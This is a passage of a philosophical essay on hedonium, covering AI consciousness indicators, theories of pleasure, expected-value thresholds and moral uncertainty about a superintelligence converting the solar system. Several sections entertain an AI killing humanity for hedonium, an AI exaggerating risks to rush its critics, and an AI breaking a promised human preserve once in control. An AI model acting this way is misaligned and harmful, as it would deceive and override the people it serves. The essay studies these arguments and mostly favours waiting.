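Biological naturalism wouldn't rule out hedonium altogether. Seth allows that life need not be based on carbon, and he thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. An AI that agreed with him could grow blissful tissue instead of making chips. By Shulman's definition this would still be hedonium if nothing else yielded more pleasure per joule. But tissue has to feed and repair itself, so the energy savings compared with ordinary brains might be much smaller than the hedonist hoped.

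### Looking for signs

In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, Butlin, Long, Bayne and colleagues (2025) propose a way to assess whether a machine is conscious without first settling which theory of consciousness is right. They take neuroscientific theories, work out which features are important according to each theory, and use those features as indicators. On global workspace theory, for example, a mental state is conscious when the system broadcasts it to many of its other processes. On higher-order theories, a conscious system represents its own mental states. Each indicator a machine has should make us somewhat more confident that it is conscious.

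An earlier paper by Butlin, Long and others listed fourteen indicators of consciousness. According to *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, that paper found no existing system with more than a few of them, but argued that engineers could probably build most of them with current techniques. It assumed computational functionalism without arguing for it, so a follower of Seth could accept every step and still doubt that a machine with all fourteen would feel anything.

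A superintelligence could presumably build in any indicator of consciousness, but each would use energy. Broadcasting information requires several processes to receive it, and representing one's own states requires something beyond the states themselves. An AI maximizing pleasure per joule has a reason to leave out anything it thinks pleasure doesn't need. *Does neural computation feel like something?* points out that people are conscious of only some levels of the brain's processing, and that it is unclear why. If the AI kept only the brain circuit most active during pleasure, it might keep a part whose activity nobody ever felt and discard whatever had made the pleasure conscious.

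Even for existing machines, the answer depends heavily on one's assumptions. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a report co-written by Seth, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) group theories by which level of a system's organisation they tie consciousness to: its behaviour, its computations, the causal structure of the physical system, its organisation as an organism, or its relations with its environment. They then combine the evidence at each level with a person's confidence that this is the level that matters. For current language models, the resulting probability of consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. They warn that these figures show how sensitive the answer is to its assumptions and are not an empirical range.

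Simple hedonium would do badly at several of these levels. It does nothing, so we would have no behaviour to judge it by. If causal structure matters, the same blissful program might be conscious on one kind of chip but not another. If consciousness requires an organism, or an organism in its surroundings, only living hedonium could qualify. Chandaria and colleagues also find that their indicators overlap closely with the features a system needs for general intelligence. A uniform block of bliss would have fewer of these features than hedonium that remembers and reflects, so the kind pluralists object to most also seems the least likely to be conscious.

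### What makes an experience pleasant

Suppose the hardware is conscious. How simple it can be and still feel pleasure depends on what pleasure is.

On *felt-quality* theories, pleasure is part of how an experience feels. In some versions, a single distinctive feeling runs through everything people enjoy. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) explains that in others, pleasantness is like loudness. Every sound has some volume, but we don't hear the volume separately from the sound. If a felt-quality theory is true, a circuit might have an intensely pleasant experience without wanting or thinking anything. Rawlette's claim that we observe the goodness of pleasure directly also requires pleasure to have a felt quality.

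On *attitudinal* theories, an experience is pleasant because of its subject's attitude to it. *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire* (Heathwood, 2006) defends a theory of this kind on the grounds that pleasures have little in common. The warmth of the sun, the taste of beer and the smell of fresh bread don't seem to share any feeling, but a person enjoying them wants to be having each of them. The theory also explains why pleasure and pain are opposites. Most felt qualities, such as the sound of middle C, have no opposite, but wanting something to happen is the opposite of wanting it not to happen.

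According to Heathwood, a sensation is a pleasure at a given time if and only if its subject desires at that time, for its own sake, that this very sensation be occurring. The words "for its own sake" exclude the sting of alcohol on a wound, which someone might want only as a sign that the alcohol is working. The desire has to occur at the same time as the sensation because a man may long for the sugary cereal of his childhood and find it disgusting when he gets it. It has to be about that very sensation because someone could wish he were smelling roses without realising that he is.

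On this theory, a circuit that has a sensation but no desires feels no pleasure, however strong the sensation. Adding a desire may take more than one extra component. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A circuit that can't act and believes nothing would then desire nothing. Heathwood has a less demanding account, which treats desire as a basic attitude of favouring something, like a mental "thumbs up". He thinks rats can feel pleasure because they want things. Hedonium could meet his conditions without language or a life plan, but it would need to be a subject that favours what it feels, as a contented animal does.

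Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini focus mainly on *language agents*, programs that combine a language model with stored memories, goals and plans. One such agent, in a simulated town called Smallville, had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party and invited the residents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that on most theories these agents have desires. If pleasure is an attitude, the agents may be capable of it, or would be after small changes to their design. If it is a felt quality, they probably aren't. Simple hedonium, by contrast, might have the felt quality but lacks desires.

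Constant bliss would be even harder to produce under another attitudinal theory, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attribute to the philosopher Timothy Schroeder. On this theory, pleasure represents an increase in how well one's desires are satisfied overall. A mind in an unchanging state has no such increase to represent. The AI would have to keep giving the mind new desires and satisfying them, or build a mind that always wrongly takes its situation to be improving.

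The AI could make a terrible mistake by choosing the wrong theory of pleasure. Heathwood discusses the philosopher Fred Feldman's example of a scientist who makes himself dizzy for his research and comes to want the dizziness for its own sake. Feldman thinks the dizziness might still not be pleasant. Heathwood replies that it must be pleasant to the scientist, and compares it to a curry that he finds delicious but that burns his mother's mouth. An AI that agreed with Heathwood could find the sensation that uses the least energy, even one that people hate, and fill the solar system with minds that strongly want it. If pleasure is a felt quality, those minds would get the sensation they want without enjoying it. The AI could guard against this by making minds that have both the quality and the desire, though this would take more energy.

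Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also question whether wellbeing requires consciousness. They imagine a being that acts exactly like a person and has beliefs, desires and achievements, but no experiences. Some people say that satisfying its desires does it no good. Suppose it now acquires one constant experience, of a white field or of mild pleasure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find it hard to believe that this would suddenly make its achievements count towards its wellbeing, so they doubt that consciousness makes the difference. One could equally conclude that the achievements don't count either way, because the being feels nothing about them.

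Even if they are right, that is little help to a hedonist whose hardware turns out not to feel. Singer and de Lazari-Radek hold that the existence of a being without experiences has no intrinsic value. Some versions of hedonism also count being pleased *that* something is so, which may not involve any sensation. On such a view, an AI might produce a great deal of value by running an astronomical number of unfeeling programs that are each pleased that two and two make four. A hedonist who finds that absurd is probably committed to the view that pleasure must be felt.

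### Asking, copying and trusting

The simplest test would be to ask the hardware whether it is happy. Simple hedonium couldn't answer unless the AI gave it a way to speak, and the AI would then be choosing what it said. Existing chatbots raise a similar problem. Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* notes that chatbots imitate text by humans, who say they are conscious, while companies make the chatbots deny it, so neither answer is very believable. It also describes a study in which a kind of lie detector suggested that the models were sincere when they claimed to be conscious and insincere when they denied it, but adds that this may also come from copying what people write.

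Close copies of human brains would be more trustworthy. Seth grants that reproducing the brain's mechanisms in enough physical detail would reproduce consciousness, and a copy's statement that it was happy would have the same kinds of causes as ours. But an exact copy of a person's brain is a person, with all a person's inefficiencies. To turn it into hedonium, the AI has to remove things. The story about silicon neurons can't justify removing them, because it depends on preserving everything the brain does. The AI might even install a component that always produces the statement "I am happy" in place of the processes that lead a person to say it.

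The AI could try each simplification on a volunteer, restore her brain afterwards and ask what it was like. But she would have to answer from memory, so a change that removed her experience but left her with a memory of bliss would pass the test, while one that produced real bliss but stored no memory of it would fail.

Perhaps a superintelligence would understand consciousness so well that people should take its word. Koch (2026), in *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, explains why intelligence alone may not be enough. Let C mean that a machine is conscious and I that it has some indicator. The odds that it is conscious, once we find the indicator, are

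P(C | I) / P(not C | I) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(I | C) / P(I | not C)].

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more often conscious systems have the indicator than unconscious ones. If we start at even odds and the ratio is 9, finding the indicator makes us 90 per cent confident. Researchers can estimate such ratios in humans, for instance by comparing people who are awake with people under anaesthetic. They can't do this for machines, because nobody has independently established that any machine is conscious. They have to use a ratio from biology and assume that it holds for machines too. If the true ratio for machines were 1, finding the indicator should have left us at 50 per cent.

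Koch suggests testing the assumption on intermediate systems, such as living neurons connected to computers. If an indicator stopped behaving as expected when researchers changed the material, that would be a reason to distrust it in machines. If it kept behaving as expected, the assumption would have passed a test, but the machines might still feel nothing.

A superintelligence could run far better tests and invent far better theories than we can. If it were conscious, it might also know from its own case that a machine can be conscious, though it would be very different from simple hedonium. The rest of us would still have to rely on its testimony. People can see whether a chess program wins and check the steps of a mathematical proof, but they can't check a report of bliss in either way. The AI might also be sincerely mistaken. If its makers trained it to raise some measure of happiness,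 it could come to believe that whatever scores highly on that measure is happy. People would have more reason to believe it if it could give an argument that those with different theories of consciousness could follow and accept.

We have evidence that other people are conscious, even though no one can prove it. Their brains are like ours and evolved in the same way, and they talk about their feelings without anyone having designed them to. The AI would replace them with machinery for which we don't have that evidence.

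### The odds a hedonist should accept

A hedonist who maximises expected pleasure doesn't need to be sure that hedonium feels. Let H be the pleasure it would produce if it works, A the pleasure that people would get from the same resources, and p the probability that it works. Leaving aside any chance of pain, she should prefer hedonium when

pH > A, or p > A/H.

If people whose consciousness is not in doubt would get one tenth as much pleasure from the same resources, hedonium is the better use of them only if it is more than 10 per cent likely to feel pleasure. If the AI thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the hardware is conscious, and a 20 per cent chance that its experience is pleasant if so, the probability of pleasure is exactly 10 per cent and the AI should be indifferent. A 5 per cent chance that the hardware would feel an equal amount of pain instead raises the threshold to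 15 per cent.

The table gives the break-even probability for several alternatives. The second row assumes, for illustration, that biological people use all of the Sun's light and need 10,000 watts each, mostly to grow food. Hedonium at 20 watts per brain-equivalent would then support 500 times as many minds. The first two rows assume that each hedonium mind is only as happy as a person. If the minds were happier, the break-even probabilities would be lower.

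| What people would otherwise do with the solar system | Their pleasure as a share of hedonium's | How likely hedonium must be to feel |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with today's population | 1 in 2 × 10^15 | 0.00000000000005% |
| Support as many biological people as the Sun allows | 1 in 500 | 0.2% |
| Get a tenth of the pleasure hedonium would yield | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Get half of the pleasure hedonium would yield | 1 in 2 | 50% |

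The calculation changes if the alternative is digital people, because they might not feel anything either. Suppose they are conscious with probability d, and hedonium can feel only if they can. If r is the probability that hedonium feels given that they do, its expected pleasure is drH and theirs is dA. The d cancels, so hedonium is better when r is greater than A/H. Doubting that silicon can feel therefore gives a hedonist a reason to prefer biological people to hedonium, but not to prefer digital people to it. She should prefer digital people only if stripping a mind down to its pleasures is likely enough to destroy those pleasures.

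Many pluralists can skip the calculation, because they would refuse the conversion even if they were certain that the hardware would be ecstatic.

### Staking everything on a tiny chance

The first row of the table is hard to accept. A chance of one in 2 × 10^15 is about the chance of winning the British lottery jackpot twice with two tickets. If the only alternative were today's population, a hedonist who maximizes expected pleasure should let the AI kill everyone for that chance. By Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, she would also have to call the conversion an existential eucatastrophe, although it would almost certainly leave a solar system in which nobody felt anything.

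The hedonist can resist this argument without giving up expected value. If chances this small count, so do equally small chances of other things. The hardware might feel agony. Rocks might already feel faintly content, as some versions of *panpsychism*, the view that all matter has some kind of mind, would allow, and the AI would destroy that contentment. The hedonist needs the chance of bliss to exceed the chance of comparable pain by about one in 10^15. People can at least argue about whether bliss or pain is more likely when the probabilities are around 1 or 10 per cent, but nobody can estimate either chance to within one in 10^15. Even for systems that researchers can already examine, Chandaria and colleagues get answers that differ by a factor of about eighty.

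Another response is to ignore any chance below some limit, such as one in a million. The answer then depends on how the AI describes the possibilities. A one in 100,000 chance that the hardware feels anything is above the limit. But if the AI lists a hundred different, equally likely ways the hardware might come to feel, each has a chance of one in ten million, and the AI ignores them all. It could apply the limit only to the total, but it would then need a rule for deciding which possibilities to add together.

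It is also hard to say where a reasonable gamble becomes reckless. Suppose today's population is certain to survive, and the AI offers to halve the chance of success in return for three times the pleasure. Each such swap raises the expected pleasure by half. After 32 swaps, the prize is nearly 2 × 10^15 times the pleasure of today's population, about what the Sun could power, and the chance of getting it is about one in four billion. Most people would refuse the first swap, since it stakes everyone's life on a coin toss. A hedonist who maximises expected pleasure has to accept all 32. One who wants to stop partway would have to explain why the next swap is worse than the one before it, which had the same terms.

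She could explain it by saying that extra pleasure adds less and less value as the total grows. If no amount of pleasure could be worth more than a thousand times what today's population enjoys, hedonium would need at least a 0.1 per cent chance of working. But her case for converting the whole solar system depended on simple addition, which this explanation gives up.

The argument about tiny chances matters most to a hedonist who expects humanity to remain roughly as it is. If she instead thinks that people could fill the solar system with happy lives of their own, the break-even chance that the hardware feels anything is somewhere between a fraction of a per cent and 50 per cent or more. Chances of that size are too large to dismiss as fantasies. At the upper end, she would need positive evidence that the hardware feels, rather than the mere possibility.

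## Acting irreversibly while ethics is unsettled

Hedonism might be false even if the AI has somehow made sure that its hardware would be ecstatic. Philosophers have argued about hedonism since antiquity without agreeing, and converting the solar system would leave nobody to continue the argument, except perhaps the AI itself. If the AI then changed its mind, it couldn't bring back the people it had killed. If it waits and hedonism turns out to be true, it can make the hedonium later. Even someone who leans towards hedonism can therefore think that converting the solar system now would be a catastrophe.

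A commenter on *Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area* argued for waiting, citing the "long reflection" that William MacAskill advocates, a period in which humanity tries to agree on what is right. If hedonium is the right goal, waiting would forgo an enormous amount of pleasure. The commenter thought this loss was small compared with the harm we could do if our moral views are wrong.

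### What a million years would cost

A million years of reflection would use up about 0.02 per cent of the roughly five billion years the Sun has left. In absolute terms, a hedonist would still lose a great deal by waiting. By the earlier estimate of what the Sun could power, a million years of hedonium would contain about 2 × 10^31 years of happy experience, whereas everyone alive today would together lose about 3 × 10^11 years by dying. But a mistaken conversion would lose everything humanity could have had, so the hedonist has to weigh that loss against the small fraction of hedonium's happiness that would be lost by waiting.

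Let p be the probability that total hedonism, the combination of hedonism and the total view, is true. If it is true, count hedonium as worth 1 and a human future as worth nothing by comparison. If it is false, count the human future as worth 1 and hedonium as worth nothing. Converting now then has an expected value of p. If reflection is sure to find the right answer, waiting has an expected value of

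0.9998p + (1 − p),

because people lose nothing by living on while they think. Waiting is better unless p is above about 99.98 per cent. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of hedonism should still wait.

The calculation changes if delay might mean the AI never acts. A government might ban hedonium forever, or people might become so attached to their lives that no argument could persuade them. Let q be the probability that waiting leads to no hedonium, given that hedonism is true. The first term becomes 0.9998(1 − q)p, and the table shows how sure of hedonism someone would have to be for converting now to be better.

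| Chance that waiting means never acting on a true hedonism | Credence in hedonism needed to convert now |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.98% |
| 1% | 99% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 100% | 50% |

The chance that a disaster destroys both humanity and the AI while it waits has a similar effect, though pluralists would lose from that too. If the chance is 10 per cent, a hedonist needs to be about 90 per cent sure of hedonism before acting now. The risk of losing the chance to act therefore matters far more than the sunlight lost by waiting. A superintelligence that already controls the solar system has less reason to hurry than a group of hedonists who expect to lose power next year.

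A second million years of delay would lose about as little value as the first, so someone who waits whenever the next loss is small will never act. To avoid this, she has to ask how likely further reflection is to change her mind. If she is 90 per cent sure of hedonism, waiting another million years loses 0.00018 on this scale, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that it will reveal hedonism to be false is more than about one in 5,500. After a hundred thousand years without a new argument, she might reasonably doubt that the chance is that high.

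### Weighing one theory against another

These calculations treat uncertainty about ethics like uncertainty about the weather. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends this approach as the default. A decision-maker has some *credence*, or degree of confidence, in each of several moral theories. An option's *choiceworthiness* on a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. To *maximise expected choiceworthiness*, she multiplies each option's choiceworthiness on each theory by her credence in that theory, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total.

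A simpler rule is to follow whichever theory seems most likely to be true. Newberry and Ord (2021) object in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* that the result depends on how finely one divides the theories. Someone might give 30 per cent credence to total hedonism and 7 per cent to each of ten slightly different versions of pluralism. Hedonism would be the theory she thought most likely, so under this rule she would convert the solar system while 70 per cent sure that this was a terrible mistake.

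Some philosophers reject all such rules and hold that people should do what the true moral theory requires, even if they can't know which theory is true. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, call this a "singularly unhelpful answer" to someone who doesn't know. This view also implies that if hedonism is true, an AI that converted the solar system into hedonium on a whim did what it should have done.

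Suppose an AI has a credence of 20 per cent in total hedonism and 80 per cent in pluralism. If it waits, it has a 10 per cent chance of eventually acting on the wrong theory, whichever is true. The loss from the delay itself is small enough to ignore.

| Option | Value if hedonism is true | Value if pluralism is true | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert now | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wait and reflect | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
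| Never convert | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

Waiting is the best option, and would be for any credence in hedonism between 10 and 90 per cent. Converting now would lower the expected value of the future from 0.9 to 0.2. If painless extinction is worth 0, that loss is an existential catastrophe by Greaves's definition when "a large fraction" means half, but not when it means 90 per cent. Even if hedonism turned out to be true, the AI would have taken a terrible gamble that happened to succeed.

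The example assumes that the two theories have equal amounts at stake, which a hedonist may dispute. She and the pluralist might agree on how good an ordinary happy afternoon is and use that as a common unit. In those units, hedonium powered by the Sun's entire output is about 2 × 10^15 times as valuable to her as today's population. If the pluralist expects humanity to stay roughly as it is, the hedonist can multiply every number in her column by roughly that factor. Converting now becomes the best option once the factor is above 36. Even if waiting carried no risk for the hedonist and lost her only the 0.02 per cent, converting now would be best with a factor above 18,000.

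This is a serious gap in the argument that delay loses little. A million-year delay would lose a tiny fraction of the value at stake for a hedonist, but that loss may be far larger than everything at stake for a pluralist with modest hopes. The argument works only if humanity has a fair chance of a future that is enormously valuable on the pluralist's theory, such as a civilisation that uses the whole Sun. If that future would be about as good under pluralism as hedonium would be under hedonism, the stakes under the two theories are comparable again and the AI should wait.

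### How the total view comes to dominate

Greaves and Ord found that differences in stakes can decide a wide range of questions about population for someone who maximises expected moral value but is unsure whether the total view or one of its rivals is correct. As the number of lives at stake grows, what she should do comes to match what the total view recommends, even if she thinks that view is probably false. This is because the amount at stake keeps growing with the population on the total view and critical-level views, but not on the other rivals they examined.

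In one of their examples, living people can give up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime wellbeing to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, with seven billion new people every century, the sacrifice is 99 times as good on the total view as it is bad on a person-affecting view. Someone should therefore accept it if her credence in the total view is more than about one per cent of her credence in the person-affecting view. In another example, the sacrifice would let humanity settle 100,000 planets, and a credence of one in 100 million in the total view would be enough.

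Applied to hedonium, the same method gives the alarming result that a tiny credence in total hedonism outweighs near certainty in a person-affecting view. Over the Sun's remaining life, hedonium would make up for everyone's lost years about 3 × 10^23 times over, so a credence of one in 3 × 10^23 would be enough. A pluralist who accepts the total view also thinks a vast amount is at stake, but she would want the Sun's energy to support people with knowledge and friendships. Uncertainty between her theory and total hedonism is therefore a good reason to wait, while the person-affecting objection to killing eight billion people has almost no weight in this calculation.

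That last consequence may seem a good enough reason to reject the method. Greaves and Ord say it would be absurd if a minute credence that setting cats on fire is wonderful could determine what someone should do. They think their own examples are more like insuring a house, because an honest enquirer should probably have at least a one per cent credence in the total view or a close relative, and because what the view recommends in those examples isn't repugnant. Killing everyone to make hedonium is repugnant to most people, so in that respect the central case is closer to the cat example.

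They also admit that the result depends on comparing stakes across theories. Some philosophers think such comparisons are meaningless. Others would rescale the theories so that each has equal influence, as the 0-to-1 scale in the worked example does, which makes it much harder to show that the total view dominates. The analysis also leaves out theories on which some outcomes can't be ranked, and it covers only the value of outcomes. If someone also has a small credence in a theory with an absolute right not to be killed, and treats violating that right as infinitely bad, that theory will in turn dominate total hedonism.

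Critical-level views complicate the finding further. According to Greaves and Ord, credences of 40 per cent in the total view and 10 per cent in a critical level of 10 have the same effect as a credence of 50 per cent in a critical level of 2. With those credences, the blissful minds in the earlier example, which each run for a second and accumulate 2 units of welfare, would add nothing. With slightly more credence in the higher critical level, each would make things worse, and trillions of trillions of them would be a disaster on the same enormous scale that made hedonium look attractive.

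Rozendal (2019) points out in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term* that asymmetric views, which give suffering more weight than happiness, are like the total view in setting no upper limit on the stakes. Someone with a little credence in an asymmetric view should therefore worry a great deal about hedonium that might contain some pain. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, however, argues that under certain circumstances many theories that don't simply add up welfare converge with theories that do. Rejecting the total view may therefore not be enough to avoid its practical conclusions.

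### Letting the theories bargain

Another approach gives each moral theory influence in proportion to its credence, regardless of how much is at stake under that theory. Bostrom suggested a *moral parliament*, and Newberry and Ord develop the idea. In the worked example, 20 of 100 delegates represent hedonism and 80 represent pluralism. They negotiate believing that a lottery will choose between the options, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Without a deal, the expected value is 0.2 for the hedonists and 0.8 for the pluralists. Waiting is worth 0.9 to both sides, so all 100 delegates should vote to wait.

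Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a formula from the mathematics of bargaining, the Nash solution. Let a and b be an option's values for the hedonists and the pluralists, and let a₀ and b₀ be what each side gets if the talks fail. The best option is the one with the highest value of

(a − a₀)^0.2 × (b − b₀)^0.8,

where the exponents are the credences. If failure would give each side its worst result, 0, then waiting scores 0.9, and converting now and never converting both score 0. Multiplying all the hedonists' values by 10^15 would multiply every score by the same number and leave the order unchanged. An astronomical theory therefore can't take over just because it is astronomical.

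But the answer depends heavily on what happens if the talks fail. Because the talks are hypothetical, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no obvious fact that could settle the matter. If the AI would leave everyone alone, the pluralists already have what they want and no reason to make a deal, so the AI never converts the solar system. If it would convert the solar system immediately, the hedonists have no reason to make a deal. The talks lead to waiting only if failure would be bad for both sides.

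Nash bargaining also works badly when no compromise is available. If the AI must either convert the solar system now or never do so, and failure to agree would give each side 0, the best option under the formula is a lottery with a 20 per cent chance of conversion. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would rule out the conversion, given the values in the table. Newberry and Ord avoid this problem by having the delegates believe there will be a lottery, when the option with the most votes actually wins. The 80 pluralists would therefore prevent the conversion.

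Their parliament has a different weakness, because separate votes can form a cycle. Two-thirds of the delegates may prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. The parliament can reverse an ordinary decision later, but if A is the conversion, the delegates who prefer C to A never get another vote, so the order of the votes could decide whether humanity survives.

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, but in the version published in 2024 they call the comparison an open question. Both methods recommend waiting in the worked example, though maximising expected choiceworthiness does so only while the stakes are comparable, and bargaining does so only if neither side can do better by refusing a deal.

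### An AI that claims to have the answer

So far we have assumed that the AI is as uncertain about ethics as everyone else. It might instead announce that it has settled the matter and that hedonism is true.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered giving a superintelligent AI the goal of doing whatever is morally right and leaving it to work out what that is. The mathematician Olle Häggström discusses this "moral rightness" proposal in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014). People have failed to work out what is objectively right, but a superintelligence might succeed, and its makers would not have to build their own moral mistakes into it. But Bostrom noted that if the answer is hedonistic utilitarianism, the AI might turn the accessible universe into hedonium and kill us all. He would prefer to reserve a galaxy for humanity.

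Häggström describes an even bleaker possibility, that every sentient being suffers more than it enjoys and evolution has given us false beliefs about our own happiness. An AI that discovered this and accepted hedonistic utilitarianism would exterminate everyone and put nothing in their place. He also suggests telling the AI to shut itself down, or do something else harmless, if it finds that there is no objective morality. The same instruction would be useful if the AI can't tell whether there is one, since "do what is right" doesn't specify how sure it must be before it acts.

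Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a superintelligence, being better than humans at all kinds of reasoning, would also be better at ethics, so it would see that killing everyone is wrong and revise its goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that an AI has to judge a new goal by some standard, and the standard it has is its current goal. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips would give up that goal only if doing so led to more paperclips, which it usually wouldn't. It might understand that killing people reduces the world's pleasure and still not change its goal.

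He thinks moral truth would bind every superintelligence only if three conditions all held:

1. *Moral realism*: there is an objectively true morality.
2. *Moral cognitivism*, in his sense: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
3. *Moral internalism*: any such agent that knows the true morality is compelled to act on it. Williams's internalism is a different view.

Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three conditions, and he doubts that all of them hold. If they all hold and hedonistic utilitarianism is true, building a superintelligence would doom us whatever goal its makers gave it. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true but at least one condition fails, the makers might be able to choose the AI's values, and would then have to decide between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe.

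If all three conditions held, a sufficiently intelligent AI would convert the solar system only if morality required or at least allowed it, so the conversion would be evidence that it was right. Otherwise, people would learn little from the conversion beyond what the AI's goals were. An AI trained to value pleasure, for example, would make hedonium whether or not hedonism was true.

### What an anti-realist can say

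*Anti-realists* reject the first condition. Müller and Cannon suggest that an anti-realist can only report that human extinction is bad "in my ethics", and can't discuss whether someone else's ethics is better. Häggström, who is highly sceptical of moral realism, calls this a straw man and says he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost every day. He cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who thinks that "it is true that" adds nothing to "it is raining" and little to a moral claim. Blackburn rejects moral realism but is as certain as realists are that it is wrong to stomp on babies.

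On a view like Blackburn's, someone who calls the conversion a catastrophe expresses her opposition to it. She can still give reasons, for example by showing a hedonist that his theory would also require killing everyone for one extra unit of pleasure, and asking whether he can accept that. But she can't accuse him of missing a fact that exists independently of anyone's attitudes.

Her reason for waiting is different. She doesn't think there is an independent truth for reflection to discover, but she may be unsure what she and other people would care about if they knew more and thought for longer. If an AI tells her that hedonism is true, she can interpret this as a prediction that they would become hedonists. People could test that prediction by thinking, but not if the AI killed them first.

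### Whether to take the AI's word

A realist has more reason to listen, since a superintelligence might know moral facts that we don't. But how much its announcement should change her view depends on how likely the AI would be to make it if hedonism were false. Suppose she starts with a credence of 20 per cent in hedonism, and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the AI would endorse it if it were true and a 30 per cent chance if it were false. Her credence should then rise to about 43 per cent. If the AI's makers had designed it to endorse hedonism whether or not it was true, her credence should stay at 20 per cent.

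If delay would lose only 0.02 per cent, the announcement would have to raise her credence from 20 to 99.98 per cent to justify converting at once. The AI would have to be about 20,000 times as likely to make it if hedonism were true as if it were false. Nobody could be that confident in a new kind of machine on a question with no agreed way to check its answers. If there were a 10 per cent chance that waiting would mean never acting, a ratio of about 40 would be enough. The AI, or anyone who wanted to hurry its critics, would therefore have a motive to exaggerate that risk.

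Häggström discusses the possibility that AIs that start with different values end up with one of a few final goals as they revise their goals. If machines that began by valuing paperclips, chess and human friendship all independently became hedonists, that might be better evidence for hedonism than one machine built by hedonists reaching the same conclusion. It still wouldn't be proof, because the machines might share a flaw in their training, or hedonism might just be a simple goal that certain kinds of minds tend to adopt.

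The AI could also give its reasons, so that people who could follow them wouldn't have to defer to it. But a superintelligence could presumably make a bad argument persuasive too, so people would want time to look for mistakes and to hear from other AIs that disagreed. A century of this would take up 0.000002 per cent of the Sun's remaining life. An AI that thought it had even a one in a million chance of being wrong could justify waiting that long, provided it believed that a mistake would destroy something of comparable value and that people had a reasonable chance of finding the mistake.

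## Leaving humanity a share

An AI unwilling to wait could convert most of what it controls now and leave the rest to humanity. Nobody would have to die, and people would keep their freedom and a region to use it in. That would answer most of the complaints about killing and extinction, but some hedonists would think the region a terrible waste, and some pluralists would think it far too small.

### The Milky Way preserve

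In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom warns that an AI told to do what is morally right might turn the universe into hedonium. He then proposes, in a passage Häggström quotes, that we let the AI convert nearly everything within reach except the Milky Way. A hundred billion other galaxies would still produce as much pleasure as possible, and humans and other animals would keep the Milky Way, where their civilisations could last for billions of years. He calls this a "nearly-as-great good (in fractional terms)" that would sacrifice much less of our own well-being. Bostrom is inclined to prefer this option. He grants that anyone who does is not putting morality above everything else, but claims that the preference is "consistent with placing great weight on morality".

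Häggström doubts that filling the rest of the universe with hedonium would justify sparing the Milky Way. He imagines Bostrom finishing the AI's programming and choosing between a universe that is all hedonium and one that is all hedonium except for the Milky Way. The other galaxies are the same either way, so Häggström thinks they are irrelevant to the choice. Within the Milky Way, Bostrom might be choosing 10^24 thriving beings over 10^45 even happier ones. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, that would be by far the most immoral act anyone on Earth had ever committed. Pointing to the hedonium elsewhere would be like excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive.

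A total hedonist has no good answer to this. Suppose astronomers discovered that the AI could reach ten times as many galaxies as they had thought. Sparing the Milky Way would then give up a tenth as large a fraction of the possible pleasure, but the same amount. Because a total hedonist simply adds up pleasure, she can't think the discovery makes sparing the Milky Way any less wrong. She could let extra pleasure count for less as the total grows, but that would weaken her case for converting so many galaxies.

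But Bostrom's claim was about how much weight a person gives to morality, and Häggström's choice between two universes omits relevant evidence about that, because it leaves out a third universe in which humanity keeps every galaxy. Someone who prefers the preserve to that universe gives up a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure she will never feel, whereas the murderer gives up nothing by leaving other people alone. The person who chooses the preserve is more like a billionaire who gives away all but ten million dollars. If it costs 5,000 dollars to save a life, he could have saved another 2,000 people. A strict utilitarian will say that he acted very wrongly, but he still gave morality great weight. So Bostrom can be right that she gives morality great weight, even if Häggström is right about how bad her choice is if hedonism is true.

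Someone would preserve just one galaxy for humanity only if she valued the first galaxy of human civilisation more than a galaxy of hedonium, and each later one less. For example, a galaxy of hedonium might be worth 10 to her, the first human galaxy 100, and each later one 1. If every human galaxy were worth 100 to her, she would want humanity to keep them all, and if every one were worth 1, she would give them all up. Valuing the first galaxy far more than the rest is reasonable for someone who mainly wants humanity to survive and flourish somewhere. Häggström shares that preference. He says he doesn't know what he would do in Bostrom's position, and that he might even be seduced by the argument from fractions.

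In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 24* (2015), a discussion thread for readers of the book, one participant found Häggström's objection profoundly uncaring. He pointed out that the universe may be infinite, and if so, one more galaxy of hedonium would not increase the total. Another participant asked whether any finite act would matter on that view. That is a good question, because the argument from infinity would also excuse torturing everyone in the Milky Way.

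The first participant also suggested that people are more likely to succeed in building a safe AI if they can expect to keep some resources. This gives even a strict hedonist a reason to offer a preserve. If the offer raises from 50 to 51 per cent the chance that the other galaxies become hedonium, she gives up one galaxy and gains the expected pleasure of a billion. But this is only a reason to make the promise, because once the AI is in control, breaking it would produce more pleasure.

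### An island of intelligent bliss

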